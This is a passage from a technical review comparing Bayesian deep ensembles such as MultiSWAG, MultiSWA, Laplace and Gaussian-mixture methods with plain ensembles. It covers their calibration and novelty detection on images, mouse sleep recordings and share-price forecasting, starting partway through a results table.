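| 10 | 0.770 | 0.782 | 0.792 | 4.4% | 7.3% |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.772 | 0.779 | 4.9% | 7.9% |

MultiSWAG started ahead but fell behind at five networks. The same happened on most of the other tasks, though on molecules some Bayesian ensembles stayed slightly ahead even with 20 networks.

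The reversal is probably due to underconfidence. A Gaussian corrects the overconfidence of one network, and averaging many networks corrects it again, so doing both can overcorrect. With 20 networks, accuracy was nearly the same for the plain ensemble (79.2%) and MultiSWAG (79.4%), so the reversal comes from the predicted probabilities rather than the predicted labels.

Further tests support this explanation. Jordahn and colleagues found that performance had already levelled off by 200 samples, so too few samples can't be the reason. Making all the Gaussians narrower improved log loss in nearly every case. For MultiSWAG with five or ten networks on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width beat the plain ensemble. They had tuned each Gaussian for a network used alone, and that width may be too large inside an ensemble.

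The Bayesian ensembles had the higher AUROC on novel inputs at every size, but the margin was very small with ten or more networks. The best type of Gaussian also varied between tasks.

If memory allows only two networks, adding Gaussians can improve both detection and the probabilities on familiar inputs, and the last-layer version uses fewer resources. With ten networks, adding Gaussians slightly improves detection but makes the probabilities less reliable. That matters if, say, a clinic treats an 80% probability as an 80% chance of being right, but less if the system only ranks inputs for review. Because SWAG and Laplace both start from finished networks, a system could also take its label probabilities from the plain ensemble and its novelty score from the Bayesian one, though it would have to compute both.

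### Mouse sleep under changed conditions

*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on recordings of brain and muscle activity. The networks label each four-second window as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The training data were 169 day-long recordings from ordinary laboratory mice. The shifted data were 50 recordings from mice with narcolepsy, mice in other laboratories, and rats.

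They trained a pool of 20 networks for each of two architectures, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU, and drew 100 random ensembles of each size from 1 to 15. The gains diminished beyond about ten networks, so they used ten. They measured these gains in macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights the three sleep stages equally, on familiar validation recordings, so the results don't show where detection levels off.

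MultiSWAG drew 30 samples around each of the same ten networks. Collecting the weights added about 10% to training. The study also includes MultiSWA, which averages each network's saved weights but draws no samples, so comparing it with MultiSWAG isolates the effect of the Gaussian.

Several of the study's metrics, including macro F1, log loss and the Brier score, measure the quality of predictions. Separate tests measure detection, all using entropy. One checks whether a whole recording comes from a shifted group. Another rejects windows of the shifted recordings, starting with the most uncertain, and averages the error rate of the remaining windows over all rejection rates.

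| Lower is better for errors | U-Sleep: shifted recordings, AUROC | U-Sleep: errors kept | CNN-GRU: shifted recordings, AUROC | CNN-GRU: errors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.72 | 0.054 | 0.75 | 0.055 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.81 | 0.027 | 0.81 | 0.036 |
| MultiSWA | 0.83 | 0.028 | 0.85 | 0.055 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.83 | 0.026 | 0.84 | 0.048 |

MultiSWAG detected shifted recordings slightly better than the plain ensemble, but MultiSWA did at least as well without any Gaussians. The improvement therefore seems to come from averaging the saved weights. Jordahn and colleagues also found that MultiSWA sometimes beat MultiSWAG.

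With CNN-GRU, the plain ensemble was clearly better than MultiSWAG at keeping errors out of the accepted predictions. This is partly because it made fewer errors that needed rejecting. On shifted recordings, its accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 86.8% for MultiSWAG.

The Gaussians were more useful for finding artifacts, which are windows with corrupted signals. With U-Sleep, mutual information detected artifacts with an AUROC of 0.54 for the plain ensemble, 0.58 for MultiSWA and 0.63 for MultiSWAG. But on windows where two human scorers disagreed, no method consistently outperformed a single network.

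On familiar recordings, MultiSWAG had a lower log loss than the plain ensemble (0.133 against 0.142 with U-Sleep), but on shifted recordings its log loss was higher (0.311 against 0.299). This is the reverse of the trade-off that Jordahn and colleagues found, so their pattern is not a general rule. MultiSWA, which has no Gaussians, again matched MultiSWAG's 0.133 on familiar recordings.

A last-layer Laplace approximation around one network gave almost the same results as the network alone, probably because the training set had about 3.5 million labels. Curvature adds up over training examples, so more data makes the Gaussian narrower.

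The detection figures for shifted recordings rely on entropy averaged over all 21,600 windows in a day-long recording, which makes detection much easier than judging one window. The older single-model systems Spindle and Somnotate detected shifted recordings better than any of these ensembles, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86, but both did worse than chance at detecting artifacts.

### Gaussians on the output

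When a network predicts a number, such as tomorrow's share price, it can output the mean and variance of a Gaussian. A standard deep ensemble trains each such network alone and merges the outputs into one Gaussian. El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles*, keep the Gaussians separate:

p(y) = Σ wₖ N(y; μₖ(x), σₖ²(x)), summed over the networks

Here x is the input and y is the number to predict. Training uses expectation-maximisation. Each maximisation step trains every network further, with more weight on the examples that network fits well.

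In one experiment, the right answer was x³ with probability 0.7 and −x³ with probability 0.3, plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. At x = 3, the answers cluster around 27 and −27. The best single Gaussian has a mean of 10.8 and a standard deviation of about 25, so it is centred on a value that almost never occurs. El-Laham and colleagues found that a one-component model behaved like this, much as a standard deep ensemble did. Two components recovered both peaks and their weights, and models with more than two still found two peaks. In another experiment, whose noise included occasional extreme values, adding components correctly gave the predictions heavier tails.

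These gains concern noise in the data rather than novelty. An input of 3 is familiar, and more training data would not merge the two peaks. The method can even make disagreement between the networks misleading, because one learns to predict 27 and the other −27, and a score based on the gap between them would flag this familiar input.

El-Laham and colleagues handle unfamiliar inputs separately, by randomly switching off parts of each network. The mixture alone was too confident outside the training range. With ordinary Gaussian noise, their method reduced the average log loss just outside that range from 7.50 to 4.10, but raised it on the training data from 2.55 to 2.70.

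Their only test on novel classes used label probabilities instead of Gaussians. They trained on nine of the ten handwritten digits and measured average entropy on the tenth. It was 0.193 for their method and 0.180 for a standard ensemble. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and average entropy on the new digit doesn't show how well entropy separates it from the other nine.

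They also compared the method with MultiSWAG on forecasting share prices, which did not test detection. For a cruise company in the months after the market shock of early 2020, the output mixture had the better log loss (5.00 against 6.21), but MultiSWAG's point forecasts were closer. For GameStop, a highly volatile share, MultiSWAG was better on both measures.

### Feature densities from several networks

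A developer can also fit a Gaussian mixture to the features of each network and average the resulting scores. The Mahalanobis score that Fang and colleagues tested varied widely between networks of the same design, so relying on one network is risky. How much averaging would help depends on how strongly the networks' scores are correlated.

The networks' scores need a common scale before they are averaged. Multiplying all 512 features of a network by ten divides its density by 10⁵¹² without changing which inputs look unusual. An average of the raw densities would therefore depend almost entirely on one network. A safer method takes the negative log density, −ln q, from each network, subtracts the mean of that score on held-back familiar images, divides by its standard deviation on the same images, and then averages across networks.

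Adding networks has an advantage over adding Gaussians here, because each network's mixture can use all the training images.

More networks can also help with feature collapse, which more Gaussians can't fix. Suppose one network gives an airplane the same features as a typical cat, so the airplane's standardised score is 0, while a second network gives it a score of 6. The average is 3. If the two networks' scores on familiar images have a correlation of 0.6, their average has a standard deviation of 0.89, so the airplane is 3.4 standard deviations above the mean for familiar images.

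Combining networks doesn't help if too many of them collapse the novel input onto familiar ones. With five networks, of which only one separates the airplane from the cats, the average score is 1.2 and its standard deviation is 0.82. The airplane is only about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores are roughly normal, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would also accept the airplane, although the one network that separates it would have easily flagged it on its own.
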